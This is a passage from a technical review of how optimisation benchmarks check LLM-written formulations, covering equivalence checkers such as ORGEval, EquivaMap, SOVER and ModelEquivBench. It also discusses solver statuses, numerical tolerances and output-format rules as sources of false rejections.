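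Two graphs with different colours always differ, though some graphs that differ also get the same colours. Suppose a problem has six yes-or-no variables and six constraints, each of which requires at least one of two variables to be 1. The constraints could link the variables in one ring of six or in two rings of three. Every variable is in two constraints either way, so in both graphs all the variables keep one colour and all the constraints keep another. But at least three variables must be 1 in the single ring, compared with four in total across the two smaller rings.

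*ORGEval* excludes such cases with a condition called symmetric decomposability. The program sets aside every node with a unique colour. The remaining nodes must split into groups that each contain the same colours exactly once, with no line joining two groups. Two identical machines with jobs of 5, 4 and 3 hours satisfy this, with one group per machine. If the jobs take 5, 4 and 4 hours, two of the jobs are also interchangeable, so the condition fails.

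When an answer fails the condition, the program returns "not equivalent". That is correct if the reference meets the condition, because a matching graph would meet it too. But if the reference had jobs of 5, 4 and 4 hours, the program would reject an exact copy of it. *ORGEval* avoids this by drawing random data, which seldom produces two identical jobs, and reports that every reference in its benchmark, Bench4Opt, meets the condition.

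Bench4Opt contains 394 word problems that keep the data in a separate file. A language model writes code that reads the file and saves the resulting formulation, and the grader compares this with the reference. Across five random sets of data, the graph comparison gave each formulation the same verdict every time. Comparing optimal values was impossible for more than 60% of the formulations, because random data made the problems infeasible, and about 6% of the other verdicts changed with the data. The graph comparison's consistency is an advantage, but it still wrongly rejects a correct formulation with a slack variable on all five sets of data.

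Speed is the other advantage. On 25 large problems that no solver had yet solved, the comparison took 32 seconds on average.

The strictness of the test also affects how to read Bench4Opt's scores. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 scored highest, at 54.8%, while the reasoning models o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 all scored between 47% and 48%. *ORGEval* suggests that errors build up over the reasoning models' many steps. These models may instead restructure problems more often, for instance by adding helpful constraints. The graph comparison would reject such answers along with the wrong ones, so the scores can't separate the two explanations.

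### A mapping from a language model, tested on one optimum

Zhai and colleagues built EquivaMap to handle answers whose variables differ from the reference's. It works like the check of a returned solution in a trusted reference model, except that a language model writes the translation. For the paint answer in units of ten litres, the steps are:

1. A language model reads the description of a reference variable, the constraints that contain it, and the same information about the answer's variables. It returns a formula, here x = 10u. A second request gives y = 10v.
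2. A solver finds an optimum of the answer, such as u = 2.4 and v = 0.8.
3. The program converts this to (24, 8) and checks it in the reference model.
4. If the attempt fails, two others may still succeed. The program accepts the answer if at least one of three attempts does.

A bad formula from the language model is unlikely to cause a false acceptance by itself, because the plan it produces will usually fail step 4. Bad formulas do cause a false rejection if they spoil all three attempts.

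The table shows how many equivalent pairs each method recognised. The "judge" is a language model that reads both formulations and decides whether they are equivalent, without using a mapping or a solver.

| Rewriting | Pairs | Graph comparison | Judge | EquivaMap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective replaced by a new variable | 232 | 0 | 210 | 232 |
| Slack variables added | 193 | 0 | 60 | 193 |
| Variables written digit by digit | 167 | 0 | 91 | 167 |
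| Valid inequalities added | 234 | 0 | 6 | 234 |
| Different units or scale | 193 | 0 | 130 | 193 |
| Variables split into a difference of two | 192 | 0 | 51 | 192 |

EquivaMap recognised every pair, including the rescaled ones that a comparison of optimal values misses. The judge did worst on valid inequalities, where it recognised 2.6% of the 234 pairs. Zhai and colleagues report 3.3%, which is the average of its rates on LPs (6.5%) and MILPs (0%).

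The judge's instructions explain part of this. The prompt tells the model to answer "equivalent" only if two formulations are the same, and "not equivalent" when unsure. A formulation with an added constraint is arguably different. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal gave another judge, based on Gemini, a prompt that allows only renaming, reordering and simple rearrangement. It accepted 226 of 243 renamed pairs but only 6 of 243 in which a linear formula had replaced the variables. These results depend on the prompt's definition of equivalence as well as the language model's skill, so a judge with a looser prompt might do much better.

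EquivaMap's perfect score comes from a fairly easy test. Every rewriting followed a fixed recipe that a linear formula can undo, and Zhai and colleagues note that they left out more intricate reformulations. EquivaMap also rejected all the non-equivalent pairs, but Zhai and colleagues made some of these by deleting constraints that were tight at the optimum. EquivaMap tests only one plan, so it can fail to detect a missing limit that doesn't affect the optimum. In the desk problem, where the answer omits the limit of 70 bookshelves, the solver returns 100 desks and EquivaMap accepts the answer.

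### A mapping from a language model, tested on every plan

Bhattacharyya and Baranwal's system, SOVER, also gets its mapping from a language model, but checks it by searching for counterexamples in two stages. It does this with Z3, a program that tests whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once.

SOVER first searches for a plan that one formulation allows and the other forbids. For the desk problem, it could find 80 bookshelves and no desks, so it reports a mismatch in the feasible sets. If Z3 proves that no such plan exists, SOVER searches for two plans that the objectives rank in different orders. If Z3 proves that no such pair exists either, the formulations pass. If Z3 can't settle a search within its ten-second limit, the verdict is "inconclusive".

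Answers in cents and answers with slack variables both pass. For the constraint 4x + 3y + s₁ = 120, Z3 treats a plan as allowed if some nonnegative value of s₁ satisfies the equation.

SOVER can also leave the data as symbols. If P stands for the grams of pigment, one proof covers every value of P. The language model then has to match the parameters of the two formulations as well as their variables.

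Bhattacharyya and Baranwal tested SOVER on 2,178 pairs from Zhai and colleagues' public dataset and reran EquivaMap on the same pairs. The table shows the number of correct verdicts:

| Change | Pairs | SOVER | EquivaMap (rerun) | Graph comparison | Declaration matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 243 | 243 | 234 | 243 | 224 |
| Digit by digit | 234 | 234 | 207 | 63 | 58 |
| Objective replaced | 243 | 243 | 233 | 0 | 0 |
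| Slack variables | 243 | 241 | 234 | 51 | 42 |
| Linear substitution | 243 | 243 | 186 | 51 | 0 |
| Rescaled objective | 243 | 242 | 166 | 243 | 0 |
| All equivalent pairs | 1,449 | 1,446 | 1,260 | 651 | 324 |
| All non-equivalent pairs | 729 | 727 | 675 | 718 | 729 |

SOVER was right on 2,173 pairs and EquivaMap on 1,935. SOVER falsely rejected 0.2% of equivalent pairs, EquivaMap 13%, graph comparison 55% and declaration matching 78%.

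### Why the two tests disagree

EquivaMap fell from a perfect score to 166 of 243 on rescaled objectives when Bhattacharyya and Baranwal reran it. The number of attempts may explain much of this drop. Zhai and colleagues allowed three, while Bhattacharyya and Baranwal blame the errors on "single-shot mappings", which suggests that they allowed one. If each attempt independently succeeded with probability 166/243, three attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that misreads a description once will probably misread it again. The rerun also used newer language models and more pairs than the original test, which used GPT-4.

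Unlike EquivaMap, SOVER gives the language model a second attempt at the mapping, after telling it that the first one failed. The prompt for this second attempt also describes several of the dataset's own rewritings, including numbers written digit by digit, variables split in two and units that are 100 times larger. SOVER's 99.8% on this dataset may therefore overstate how well it would do on formulations that people or language models write freely.

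The results disagree most sharply for graph comparison, which recognised none of Zhai and colleagues' 193 pairs with a different scale but all 243 of Bhattacharyya and Baranwal's. The first result is expected, because the graph Zhai and colleagues describe stores each variable's objective coefficient, and changing euros to cents therefore changes the colours. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal don't list what their graph stores, but since it accepted every rescaled objective, it must either leave out the objective's coefficients or bring them to a common scale. For example, it might record only which variables appear in which constraints. Such a graph would also miss a wrong price for paint, so the 243 correct verdicts aren't evidence that graph comparison in general tolerates rescaling.

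The results for slack variables also differ between the two tests. Graph comparison accepted 0 of 193 pairs in the first and 51 of 243 in the second. The 50 extra pairs may be problems where the recipe for adding slack variables had nothing to change, which would also explain why declaration matching accepted 42 pairs. The digit-by-digit row fits the same explanation, since the second test had 67 more pairs than the first and graph comparison accepted 63. If this explanation is right, graph comparison accepted almost none of the pairs that really contained the change.

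### What SOVER's test left out

Bhattacharyya and Baranwal excluded the pairs with added valid inequalities, the group on which the judge had performed worst. They explain that they focus on structural equivalence rather than behaviour that depends on the instance or the solver.

The exclusion matters because a valid inequality may hold for only one set of data. For example, if each tin needs 2 grams of pigment and the workshop has 41, the cutting plane x + y ≤ 20 excludes no feasible plan for full tins. If SOVER replaces the 41 with a symbol P, Z3 can choose P = 60 and find a plan with 30 tins, which the cutting plane forbids. The resulting mismatch is a false rejection if the code only has to work for 41 grams.

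Neither test includes symmetry-breaking constraints. SOVER, which uses the stronger proof, rejects a correct answer that adds one, because Z3 will find a plan that only the reference allows. EquivaMap accepts the same answer. The 0.2% false rejection rate therefore applies only to rewritings that keep every plan the reference allows.

SOVER scored lower on a smaller, more varied test from Robbins and colleagues' FormulationBench, which includes problems from EvoCut, the system that proposes constraints to speed up solvers. SOVER was right in 111 of 116 comparisons (95.7%) from 20 base problems. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal don't say how many of the five errors were false rejections. FLARE, Robbins and colleagues' verification system, instead uses language models to help prove theorems about reformulations.

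SOVER can also check some nonlinear formulations. In one example with two cylindrical water tanks, one formulation chooses the volumes and the other chooses the radii. No linear formula turns a radius into a volume, so EquivaMap's format can't express the mapping. For such cases SOVER replaces Z3 with dReal, which works to a small tolerance. SOVER accepted 99 of 100 equivalent nonlinear pairs and rejected all 50 non-equivalent ones. The one false rejection came from an incomplete mapping.

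SOVER took about 7 seconds per comparison on average, of which the proof took 0.03 seconds. The language model took up nearly all of the time and caused some of the errors. On larger problems, the proof could take longer than the language model, because proofs can become exponentially harder as the number of integer variables and constraints increases.

### Exact proofs and the verdict "unknown"

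Zhu and Xu designed ModelEquivBench to give a verdict only when it has evidence that another program can check. It uses no language model. It runs the submitted code, reads the exported formulation as exact fractions, and tries a fixed list of simple mappings. If none fits, it returns "unknown", because a mapping outside the list might still work.

When a mapping fits, the program tries to prove that each formulation's feasible set contains the other's. Suppose an answer to the paint problem adds x ≤ 30. To prove that this excludes no plan, the program looks for a way to derive it from the existing constraints. A quarter of the machine-time limit is

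x + 0.75y ≤ 30,

and since y can't be negative, x can't exceed 30. The multipliers, ¼ for machine time and ¾ for y ≥ 0, form a certificate that anyone can verify with simple arithmetic. To prove that two sets differ, the program gives a plan that belongs to only one of them.

This kind of derivation must also hold for fractional values, so it can't show that x + y ≤ 20 follows from 2x + 2y ≤ 41 when x and y must be whole numbers. The tightest bound it can derive is x + y ≤ 20.5. For small problems with only yes-or-no variables, the program instead tries every combination.

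It did this for B40_BASE_0031, the problem on which two simple graders rejected Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct formulation. The reference has as many variables and inequalities as the answer, and the mapping leaves every variable unchanged, so neither extra variables nor a unit change can explain the rejections. A smaller example shows how both graders can fail. Suppose the task is to maximise 2a + 3b, where a and b are 0 or 1. One formulation has 3a + 5b ≤ 7 and the other a + b ≤ 1:

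| a, b | 3a + 5b ≤ 7 | a + b ≤ 1 | 2a + 3b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | allowed | allowed | 0 |
| 1, 0 | allowed | allowed | 2 |
| 0, 1 | allowed | allowed | 3 |
| 1, 1 | forbidden | forbidden | 5 |

The two constraints allow the same three combinations, and the best value is 3 under either one. A graph comparison still rejects the pair because their coefficients differ. A grader that lets the variables take fractions before solving also rejects the pair, because the first formulation then gives 4.4, at a = 1 and b = 0.8, while the second gives 3.

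Zhu and Xu applied ModelEquivBench to answers from three language models. Each model answered 173 problems from Bench4Opt in two wordings, which makes 346 answers, and many of these never produced a readable formulation. The table covers the rest:

| Outcome | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable answers | 334 | 156 | 196 |
| No mapping found | 57 | 26 | 32 |
| Mapping found, feasible sets undecided | 163 | 85 | 77 |
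| Feasible sets proved different | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Feasible sets proved equal | 108 | 41 | 84 |
| Proved equal, but graph comparison rejects | 25 | 8 | 18 |

Graph comparison rejected 51 (22%) of the 233 answers whose feasible sets were proved equal to the reference model's. Language models wrote these answers themselves, so this rate reflects ordinary grading more closely than the results for artificial rewritings do.

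It still isn't a false rejection rate for *ORGEval*. Zhu and Xu wrote their own version of the graph comparison and don't claim that it behaves exactly like the official one. Models with the same feasible set can also have different objectives, and a checker should reject an answer that maximises the wrong quantity over the right plans. Such answers may be rare, since the program proved that the objectives ranked plans in the same order for 269 answers and in different orders for only one. Zhu and Xu don't report how many of the 51 are among the 269.

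The 22% could also be too low. The calculation included only answers that matched the reference under one of a few simple mappings and were then proved equivalent. Answers with a more unusual structure are less likely to meet either condition, and graph comparison is more likely to reject them. For example, the program reached no decision on the projected feasible set of any answer with auxiliary variables, so the 233 can't show how graph comparison treats such answers.

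The results for the two wordings weakly suggest the same effect. The program settled the feasible-set question for 138 of 345 readable answers to structured descriptions, which name the variables, and for 108 of 341 answers to concise ones. The differences for the individual models were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

### How a grader can use "unknown"

Across the three language models, the program could not settle the feasible-set question for 440 of 686 readable answers (64%). It found no mapping in 115 cases and reached its two-minute limit in 96. Its proof methods could not handle most of the others.

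If a benchmark counts these answers as wrong, GPT-5.4 scores 108 of 334, or 32%. If it counts them as right, GPT-5.4 scores 98%, because the program proved only six feasible sets different. That range is too wide to show how good GPT-5.4 is at modelling.

Leaving undecided answers out of the score favours conventional formulations. In an extreme case, two language models each give 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. The first writes its correct answers like the reference, and the checker proves all 80 equivalent. The second writes them in a form that the checker can't handle. If the checker refutes all the wrong answers, the first language model scores 80 out of 100 and the second scores 0 out of 20, although both solved 80 problems.

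The other methods are also sometimes inconclusive, but their scores don't show it. EquivaMap returns "not equivalent" when its language model finds no usable formula, and Bhattacharyya and Baranwal don't report how often SOVER was inconclusive. A grader that treats a failed search as proof that two models differ will give a verdict in every case, but it will also reject more correct models.

Running the checks in sequence wastes less information. Graph comparison can go first, because it is fast and its acceptances are reliable when the reference meets the symmetry condition. Answers it rejects then go to a checker that can prove equivalence or produce a counterexample. If the result is "unknown", the grader can test the returned plan in the reference model, and a person can review any answers that are still unresolved.

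Zhu and Xu's graph comparison accepted 362 of the 686 readable answers, and the proofs would accept up to 51 more if the objectives also matched. That would leave about 270 answers, roughly two in five, for the plan check. Acceptance by that check is weaker evidence, because it covers only one plan on one set of data, and a benchmark can report it separately.

Requiring a counterexample for each rejection also helps the benchmark's author find references that are too strict, because the author can check the counterexample against the problem text. A proof alone can't reveal this fault, because it compares the answer only with the reference.

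## Solver statuses, time limits and numerical tolerances

A grader can compare values or plans only if the solver returns them. Sometimes the solver reports that no plan exists, runs out of time or finds a plan that it hasn't proved optimal, and the answer may still be correct. Even a run that ends normally returns numbers that are accurate only to within small tolerances.

### What each status proves

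A solver's status describes the model it received, which may not match the problem in the text. The solver reports "optimal" for the paint formulation without its pigment limit, just as it does for the correct one.

| Status | What it proves about the model | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | A feasible solution exists, and no other is better by more than a tolerance | Whether other solutions are equally good |
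| Infeasible | No solution satisfies all the constraints | Which constraints are at fault |
| Unbounded | The objective can improve forever in some direction | Whether any feasible solution exists |
| Infeasible or unbounded | There is no finite optimum | Which of the two applies |
| Time limit, with a solution | A feasible solution exists | Whether a better one exists |
| Time limit, without a solution | Nothing | Whether the model is feasible |
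| Numerical trouble | Often nothing | Whether rounding errors spoiled the result |

Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes* defines an "unbounded" model as having a direction that improves the objective without limit, so an unbounded model may still have no feasible solution. For example, suppose a model maximises x, which has no upper limit, and requires another variable z to be at least 5 and at most 3. Increasing x always improves the objective, but no value of z meets both requirements.

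A status can also depend on the solver's settings. In the forum thread *Same model different results* (Winkler and Chris, 2019), a solver reported that a minimisation model was infeasible, although its optimal value was 10,000.1. The program had set a cutoff of 0, which limited the solver to solutions with an objective of 0 or less. A grader can avoid blaming the formulation by rerunning the model with the default settings.

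### When a correct answer ends with an unexpected status

Suppose the workshop has promised a customer 25 litres of the first paint and 10 litres of the second. The order needs 130 minutes and 45 grams, more than the workshop has of either, so a correct formulation is infeasible. If the reference omits the order by mistake, its stored value is still 80, and the grader rejects the correct answer, "infeasible".

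An infeasible problem has no optimal value, as *ORGEval* points out, so correcting the reference doesn't help a grader that can only compare numbers. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (Guan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by allowing two kinds of label. A numeric label requires the status "optimal" and a matching value, while a label such as "infeasible" requires that status.

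A matching status is weak evidence that a formulation is correct. A formulation that includes the paint order but omits the pigment limit is also infeasible, because the order needs too much machine time. Feasible data provide a better test, and a benchmark's author can guarantee feasibility by choosing a plan first and then setting limits that allow it. For the plan (10, 10), the limits in the original paint problem must be at least 70 minutes of machine time, 30 grams of pigment and 10 litres of sales.

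An unbounded problem can cause a mismatch even when the answer and the reference are identical. Suppose the text mentions only the sales limit, so the model is to maximise 2x + 4y subject to y ≤ 16 and x, y ≥ 0. A solver runs a presolve step to simplify the model before the main algorithm starts. Presolve may detect that each extra litre of x adds 2 euros and that nothing limits x. Earnings are then unlimited if any feasible plan exists; otherwise, the model is infeasible. Presolve can stop there and report "infeasible or unbounded". A grader that requires the status "unbounded" then rejects a correct answer.

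Gurobi advises users to set the DualReductions parameter to 0, reset the model and solve it again, which should show whether the model is infeasible or unbounded. With any solver, the grader can instead replace the objective with zero. If the solver then finds a feasible solution, the original model was unbounded.

Time caps cause false rejections when a correct formulation is slow. Guan and colleagues stop each program after 10 seconds, and Zhu, Cao and colleagues stop theirs after 30. *PEARL* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trains language models to test and revise solver code, allows 120 seconds. The choice of cap can decide the verdict. In the study by Li, Huang and colleagues, the direct formulation was about 236 times slower than the expert's dual. If the dual took 0.1 seconds to solve, the direct formulation would need about 24 seconds, so it would fail under the 10-second cap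 and pass under the other two.

Most benchmark word problems are small enough that time limits probably stop few correct answers. Limits are more likely to do so on larger problems. *ORGEval* sampled 25 problems classed as easy in MIPLIB, a public collection of MILPs. They averaged 1,848 variables and constraints, and evaluating each one with a solver took about an hour.

Lu and colleagues treat time limits as noise in the training environment. That is reasonable for a program that takes 119 seconds on one run and 121 on the next, but the error is systematic for a formulation that always needs ten minutes, because it fails every time.

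A grader that kills the program at the time cap also loses the best solution found so far. Setting the solver's own time limit slightly below the cap avoids this, because the solver then stops by itself and can report what it has found.

### Optima without a proof

While solving a MILP, a solver tracks the best solution found so far, called the incumbent, and a bound that no solution can beat. Suppose the task is to minimise a cost, the incumbent costs 1,000 euros and the bound is 950. The solver's relative optimality gap is the difference divided by the incumbent's value:

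(1,000 − 950) / 1,000 = 5%.

The solver reports "optimal" when this gap falls below a preset limit. The incumbent may have been optimal long before that, since proving that no better solution exists can take much longer than finding the best one.

A solver may find an optimal plan but run out of time before proving it optimal. A grader that accepts only the status "optimal" then rejects the answer. But if the reference model has a proven optimum of 1,000, any plan that satisfies its constraints and achieves 1,000 is optimal, and the answer's own run doesn't need to repeat the proof.

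When the values differ, the solver's bound can show whether a longer run might help. The answer's true optimum must lie between 950 and 1,000. If the reference optimum is 900, the formulation is wrong and more time won't help. If it is 980, a longer run could show whether the two optima match.

The scorer in *PEARL* reads the objective value of the solver's current solution and doesn't separately require an optimal status. This avoids rejecting an optimal solution that the solver hasn't proved optimal, but it can also accept a wrong formulation if the solver stops early at a solution with the correct objective value. For example, a model of the paint problem that omits the pigment limit has an optimum of 100, but a run that stopped at (8, 16) would report the correct value of 80. Testing the plan in the reference model wouldn't expose the mistake either, because (8, 16) is a correct plan.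 A solver finishes the paint problem too quickly for this to happen, but it could happen on a large problem.

Tso and colleagues use "gap" for the distance between an answer and the proven optimum. In ConstraintBench, where language models write plans directly, the gap of a plan p in a minimisation problem is

(f(p) − f\*) / |f\*|,

where f(p) is the plan's objective value and f\* is the optimal value. For maximisation the sign is reversed. A feasible plan counts as optimal if its gap is below 0.1% in size. For example, the paint plan (24, 7.99) earns 79.96 euros, so its gap is 0.04/80, or 0.05%, and it passes. If the workshop sells only full tins, earnings are always an even number and the next-best plans earn 78. Their gap is 2.5%, so only true optima pass.

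Across ConstraintBench, the share of answers counted as optimal rises from 17.1% at a threshold of 0.1% to 24.4% at 1% and 38.1% at 5%. The threshold matters more for some problems than for others. Raising it from 0.1% to 1% increases the share from 10.8% to 36.7% in order fulfilment but leaves it at 14.2% in bin packing. Most of the extra answers are probably near misses rather than optimal solutions with rounding errors, because no solver produced them.

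A tight grading threshold can reject correct formulations. Suppose the true minimum cost is 1,000,000 euros, and the solver stops once its optimality gap falls below 0.01%. The reference run might stop at 1,000,050 and a correct answer at 1,000,000, both with the status "optimal". They differ by 0.005%, so a grader that allows only a relative difference of 10⁻⁶ rejects the better answer. Solving both models to a much smaller gap prevents this, but the runs take longer.

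### Small violations and almost-whole numbers

Solvers calculate with rounded numbers, so they treat a constraint as satisfied if the violation is below a feasibility tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.000001, a solver could return the paint plan (8.000001, 16). This plan uses 40.000001 grams of pigment, so a grader that recomputes the constraint and allows no more than 40 grams rejects it. The plan also earns 80.000002 euros, slightly more than the optimum, which gives a small negative gap. Tso and colleagues observe such gaps in problems with continuous variables and accept those within the threshold.

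The grader's tolerance should be at least as large as the solver's, and a change of units may require a larger one. If an answer expresses paint in tens of litres, its sales limit might be v ≤ 1.6. The solver could then return v = 1.600001, which becomes 16.00001 litres in the reference model. This exceeds the 16-litre limit by ten times the solver's tolerance, although the formulation is correct.

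An integrality tolerance lets whole-number variables deviate slightly from whole numbers, so a solver may return 0.9999999 where the formulation requires 1. Python's int() function turns this into 0, so a grader that uses it could remove a selected item from a correct plan. Rounding to the nearest whole number avoids this error.

Rounding can cause a different problem when a tiny fraction has a large effect. Suppose d is 1 if a depot is open and 0 if it is closed, and a constraint limits shipments from the depot to 1,000,000d. The solver might return d = 0.000001 and a shipment of one unit. If the grader rounds d to 0, the limit becomes 0 and the shipment exceeds it. The plan is unusable as it stands, but the formulation is correct. The grader can fix d at 0 and solve again for the shipments before deciding whether to reject the code.

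Some interfaces report these cases separately. When called from AMPL, a modelling language, Gurobi returns code 0 for an optimal solution, 1 if it has rounded the integer variables, and 2 if some variables that should be integers aren't whole numbers. A grader that accepts only code 0 rejects the other two. Code 100 means that the solver couldn't meet its optimality tolerances.

The reported optimal value can also be off by more than the solver's tolerance. Gurobi's *Dealing with epsilon-optimal solutions* explains that the simplex method may stop at the wrong end of a long edge that is almost parallel to the objective. For example, suppose each unit of movement along the edge improves the objective by 0.0000005, and the solver ignores improvements below 0.000001 per unit. If the edge is 10 million units long, the solver misses a total improvement of 5. Gurobi advises keeping the ranges of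 the variables small.

Loosening the grader's value tolerance would hide modelling errors as well as many of these discrepancies. Guan and colleagues use a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ in training and 0.05 in evaluation, and an answer passes if either its absolute or its relative error is within the tolerance. In one of their examples, the task is to find the fewest carts that can carry 80 golfers. A golf cart carries four people, a pull cart carries one, and at most 60% of the carts may be golf carts. The correct answer is 29, but a formulation that allows fractions of a cart returns about 28.57. This is 1.5% too low, so it fails in training but would pass in evaluation. The absolute test is even more lenient when the correct value is small. For example, if the best return on a portfolio is 0.04, an answer of 0 passes in evaluation.

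*PEARL* uses an absolute tolerance of 0.001 in training, whatever the size of the optimum. If the correct return is 0.0005, an answer of 0 passes. For a cost of 5 million euros, the tolerance is far stricter than a solver's usual gap. The final evaluation uses the scaled 10⁻⁶ rule from Zhu, Cao and colleagues, which is stricter than the training rule for values below 999 and looser above.

SOVER, Bhattacharyya and Baranwal's equivalence checker, includes tolerances in its definition of equivalence for nonlinear formulations. An exact optimum of either formulation must translate into a solution of the other whose objective value is within 0.001 of the best. dReal, the tool underlying SOVER, may relax a condition by 0.00001, so it can report a possible mismatch at the boundary of two identical feasible sets. To avoid these false alarms, SOVER checks only for mismatches larger than 0.001. A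 possible counterexample from dReal never counts as proof of equivalence.

This could let through a formulation that requires 99.9995 cubic metres of water storage instead of 100, which is harmless. But the effect of a fixed tolerance depends on the units. If the objective is in millions of euros, a tolerance of 0.001 is 1,000 euros.

### Which status pairs to accept

The table gives a verdict for each pair of statuses on one set of data. It assumes that the reference status is correct, that both sides use the same units and sign, and that the grader can test plans in the reference model.

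| Answer's status | Reference is optimal | Reference is infeasible | Reference is unbounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | accept if the values match, otherwise reject | reject | reject |
| Infeasible | reject | accept | reject |
| Unbounded | reject | rerun | accept |
| Infeasible or unbounded | reject | rerun | rerun |
| Time limit, with a solution | accept if the plan is optimal in the reference, otherwise rerun | reject | rerun |
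| Time limit, without a solution | rerun | rerun | rerun |
| Numerical trouble | accept if the plan is optimal in the reference, otherwise rerun | rerun | rerun |

When rerunning a program, the grader should set the objective to zero or change the presolve setting if the status was ambiguous, allow more time if the solver timed out, and use smaller variable ranges if there was numerical trouble. If the result is still unclear, the grader should abstain and report the answer separately. It shouldn't count timeouts as correct, because a program that never finishes would then pass.

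The grader doesn't need to rerun a model that returns "infeasible or unbounded" when the reference has an optimum, because either outcome contradicts the reference. It can also skip the rerun after a timeout if the solver's bound already rules out the reference value.

Each "accept" carries a risk of false acceptance:

- If both are optimal with the same value, the answer may omit a constraint that doesn't affect this optimum, such as the paint problem's machine-time limit.
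- If both are infeasible, the answer may omit one of several constraints that conflict with the order, or contain a contradiction of its own.
- If both are unbounded, the answer may have the wrong objective. With only the sales limit, maximising 5x is as unbounded as maximising 2x + 4y. The answer may also be infeasible despite its improving direction, which a run with a zero objective would reveal.
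- If the answer timed out with an optimal plan, its formulation may allow a better but forbidden plan that the solver hadn't reached.
- If the answer had numerical trouble but returned an optimal plan, the same code may return a bad plan on other data.

*ORGEval*'s definition of lossless reduction treats "infeasible" and "unbounded" as the same status. A grader that did the same would avoid some reruns, but it would also accept an infeasible formulation of an unbounded problem.

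The "optimal" column requires a proven optimum, which some benchmarks lack. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) takes its reference values for 1,132 scheduling problems from public collections. Some are proven optima, and others are only the best reported. Suppose the best-known schedule takes 980 hours and an answer takes 970. If the 970-hour schedule satisfies every constraint in the reference model, the grader should accept it and update the best-known value, though the reference model may itself lack a constraint. If the answer's solver instead reports 1,000 hours as optimal, the grader can reject the formulation because it excludes the 980-hour schedule, which is known to work.

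## Output formats and naming conventions

A grader must find the answer in a language model's response before judging it, so most benchmarks prescribe an output format. A response that departs from this format can fail even when its formulation, code and plan are all correct.

### What format checks demand

Each answer in this table solves the paint problem correctly but fails a format check:

| What the grader expects | A correct answer that fails |
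|---|---|
| The program between an opening and a closing tag | The whole program, but no closing tag |
| JSON, a text format for named values, with numbers as the values | `{"x": "8", "y": "16"}`, where the inner quotation marks turn the numbers into text |
| The variable names x and y | `{"paint1": 8, "paint2": 16}` |
| The formulation in a file called candidate.lp | The same formulation in a file called paint.lp |
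| Code that uses the CPMpy library | Code that uses OR-Tools and prints the same plan |
| A number with no unit | "80 euros" |

The more detailed prompts for DCP-Bench-Open combine several of these demands. Michailidis and colleagues tell the language model to print JSON with exactly the names the problem gives, in the same capitalisation and with nothing added. The values must be integers or lists of integers, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The CPMpy version also requires the program to name its model object `model`. The integer rule suits a benchmark of discrete problems, but it would exclude fractional paint plans.

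The choice of library can change a score considerably. With the most detailed prompt, gpt-5.1 solved 70.1% of the problems in CPMpy, 68.9% in OR-Tools and only 37.8% in MiniZinc. Kimi K2 solved fewer than gpt-5.1 in CPMpy (66.5%) and OR-Tools (64.0%) but more in MiniZinc (49.4%). A program with a MiniZinc syntax error is broken, so the lower MiniZinc scores aren't evidence of false rejection. But a benchmark that allows only one library measures knowledge of that library as well as skill at modelling.

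### When a format rejection is false

Whether a format rejection is false depends on whether the prompt stated the requirement, and whether the grader needs it to read the answer.

Suppose the prompt asks for x and y by name, and the program prints only `[16, 8]`. The plan earns 64 euros if the first number is x and 80 if it is y. The grader is right to reject this output, because the prompt asked for the names and neither the grader nor the workshop owner can tell which number is which without them. The rejection is still weak evidence of poor modelling, since the formulation behind the numbers may be correct.

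Suppose the program prints `{"x": 8, "y": 16, "profit": 80}` although the prompt forbids extra names. The grader doesn't need this rule, because it can find x and y and ignore the rest. Rejecting the output is still fair if the workshop's software crashes on an unexpected name, since the format is then part of the task. But the rejection is false if the benchmark's score is presented as accuracy in optimisation modelling. Designers who also want to measure how well language models follow instructions need a separate score for that.

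If the prompt never mentioned the format, rejecting a readable, correct answer over its format is always a false rejection. A language model that prints "80 euros" cannot infer from the prompt that the grader accepts only a bare number. An unlabelled `[16, 8]` is harder to judge because the prompt's omission makes it ambiguous. The grader should look in the code for the order of the variables, or abstain.

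A grader should require a particular format only when the response and the problem text together would otherwise leave more than one possible answer, not because its parser is crude. For example, a case-sensitive parser that expects `x` and `y` can't read `{"X": 8, "Y": 16}`, but anyone who knows the problem would understand it.

Checkers of mathematics answers have similar problems, and researchers have measured them more often. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct mathematics answers on average, but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one checker produced 10.4% false rejections and no false acceptances. The method of extracting the answer alone can shift a MATH score by up to 10 points. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct answers without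 changing their meaning and found that four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one of them, whitespace and punctuation, such as a final full stop, accounted for 93.0% of the failures. These rates come from short mathematical answers, so they don't show how often graders of optimisation code make the same mistakes.

Xin also separates errors from differences in specification, counting a rejection as an error only if the checker is documented to handle that form of answer. Xin excludes rejections caused by units or surrounding text, because checkers legitimately differ on them. This is sensible for comparing software but too lenient for judging a benchmark. A checker's documentation may list units as unsupported, but the language model is given only the prompt. If the prompt doesn't mention units, a rejection of "80 euros" is false even when the checker works as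 documented.

### ModelEquivBench's export stage

For ModelEquivBench, Zhu and Xu ask for a single self-contained program that saves its formulation as candidate.lp or in MPS, another standard file format, and they give it at most 30 seconds to run. This stage doesn't require a solver result, so an infeasible or unbounded formulation can pass. Each language model had one attempt at each of the 346 prompts, with no repairs:

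| Outcome | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable formulation | 334 | 156 | 196 |
| Response arrived, but no readable formulation | 12 | 181 | 131 |
| Formulation of an unsupported type | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| No response because of a service error | 0 | 9 | 17 |

The paper's main results table counts all 190 of Sonnet's missing formulations as failures of the language model, but the supplement identifies nine of them as timeouts at the service provider.

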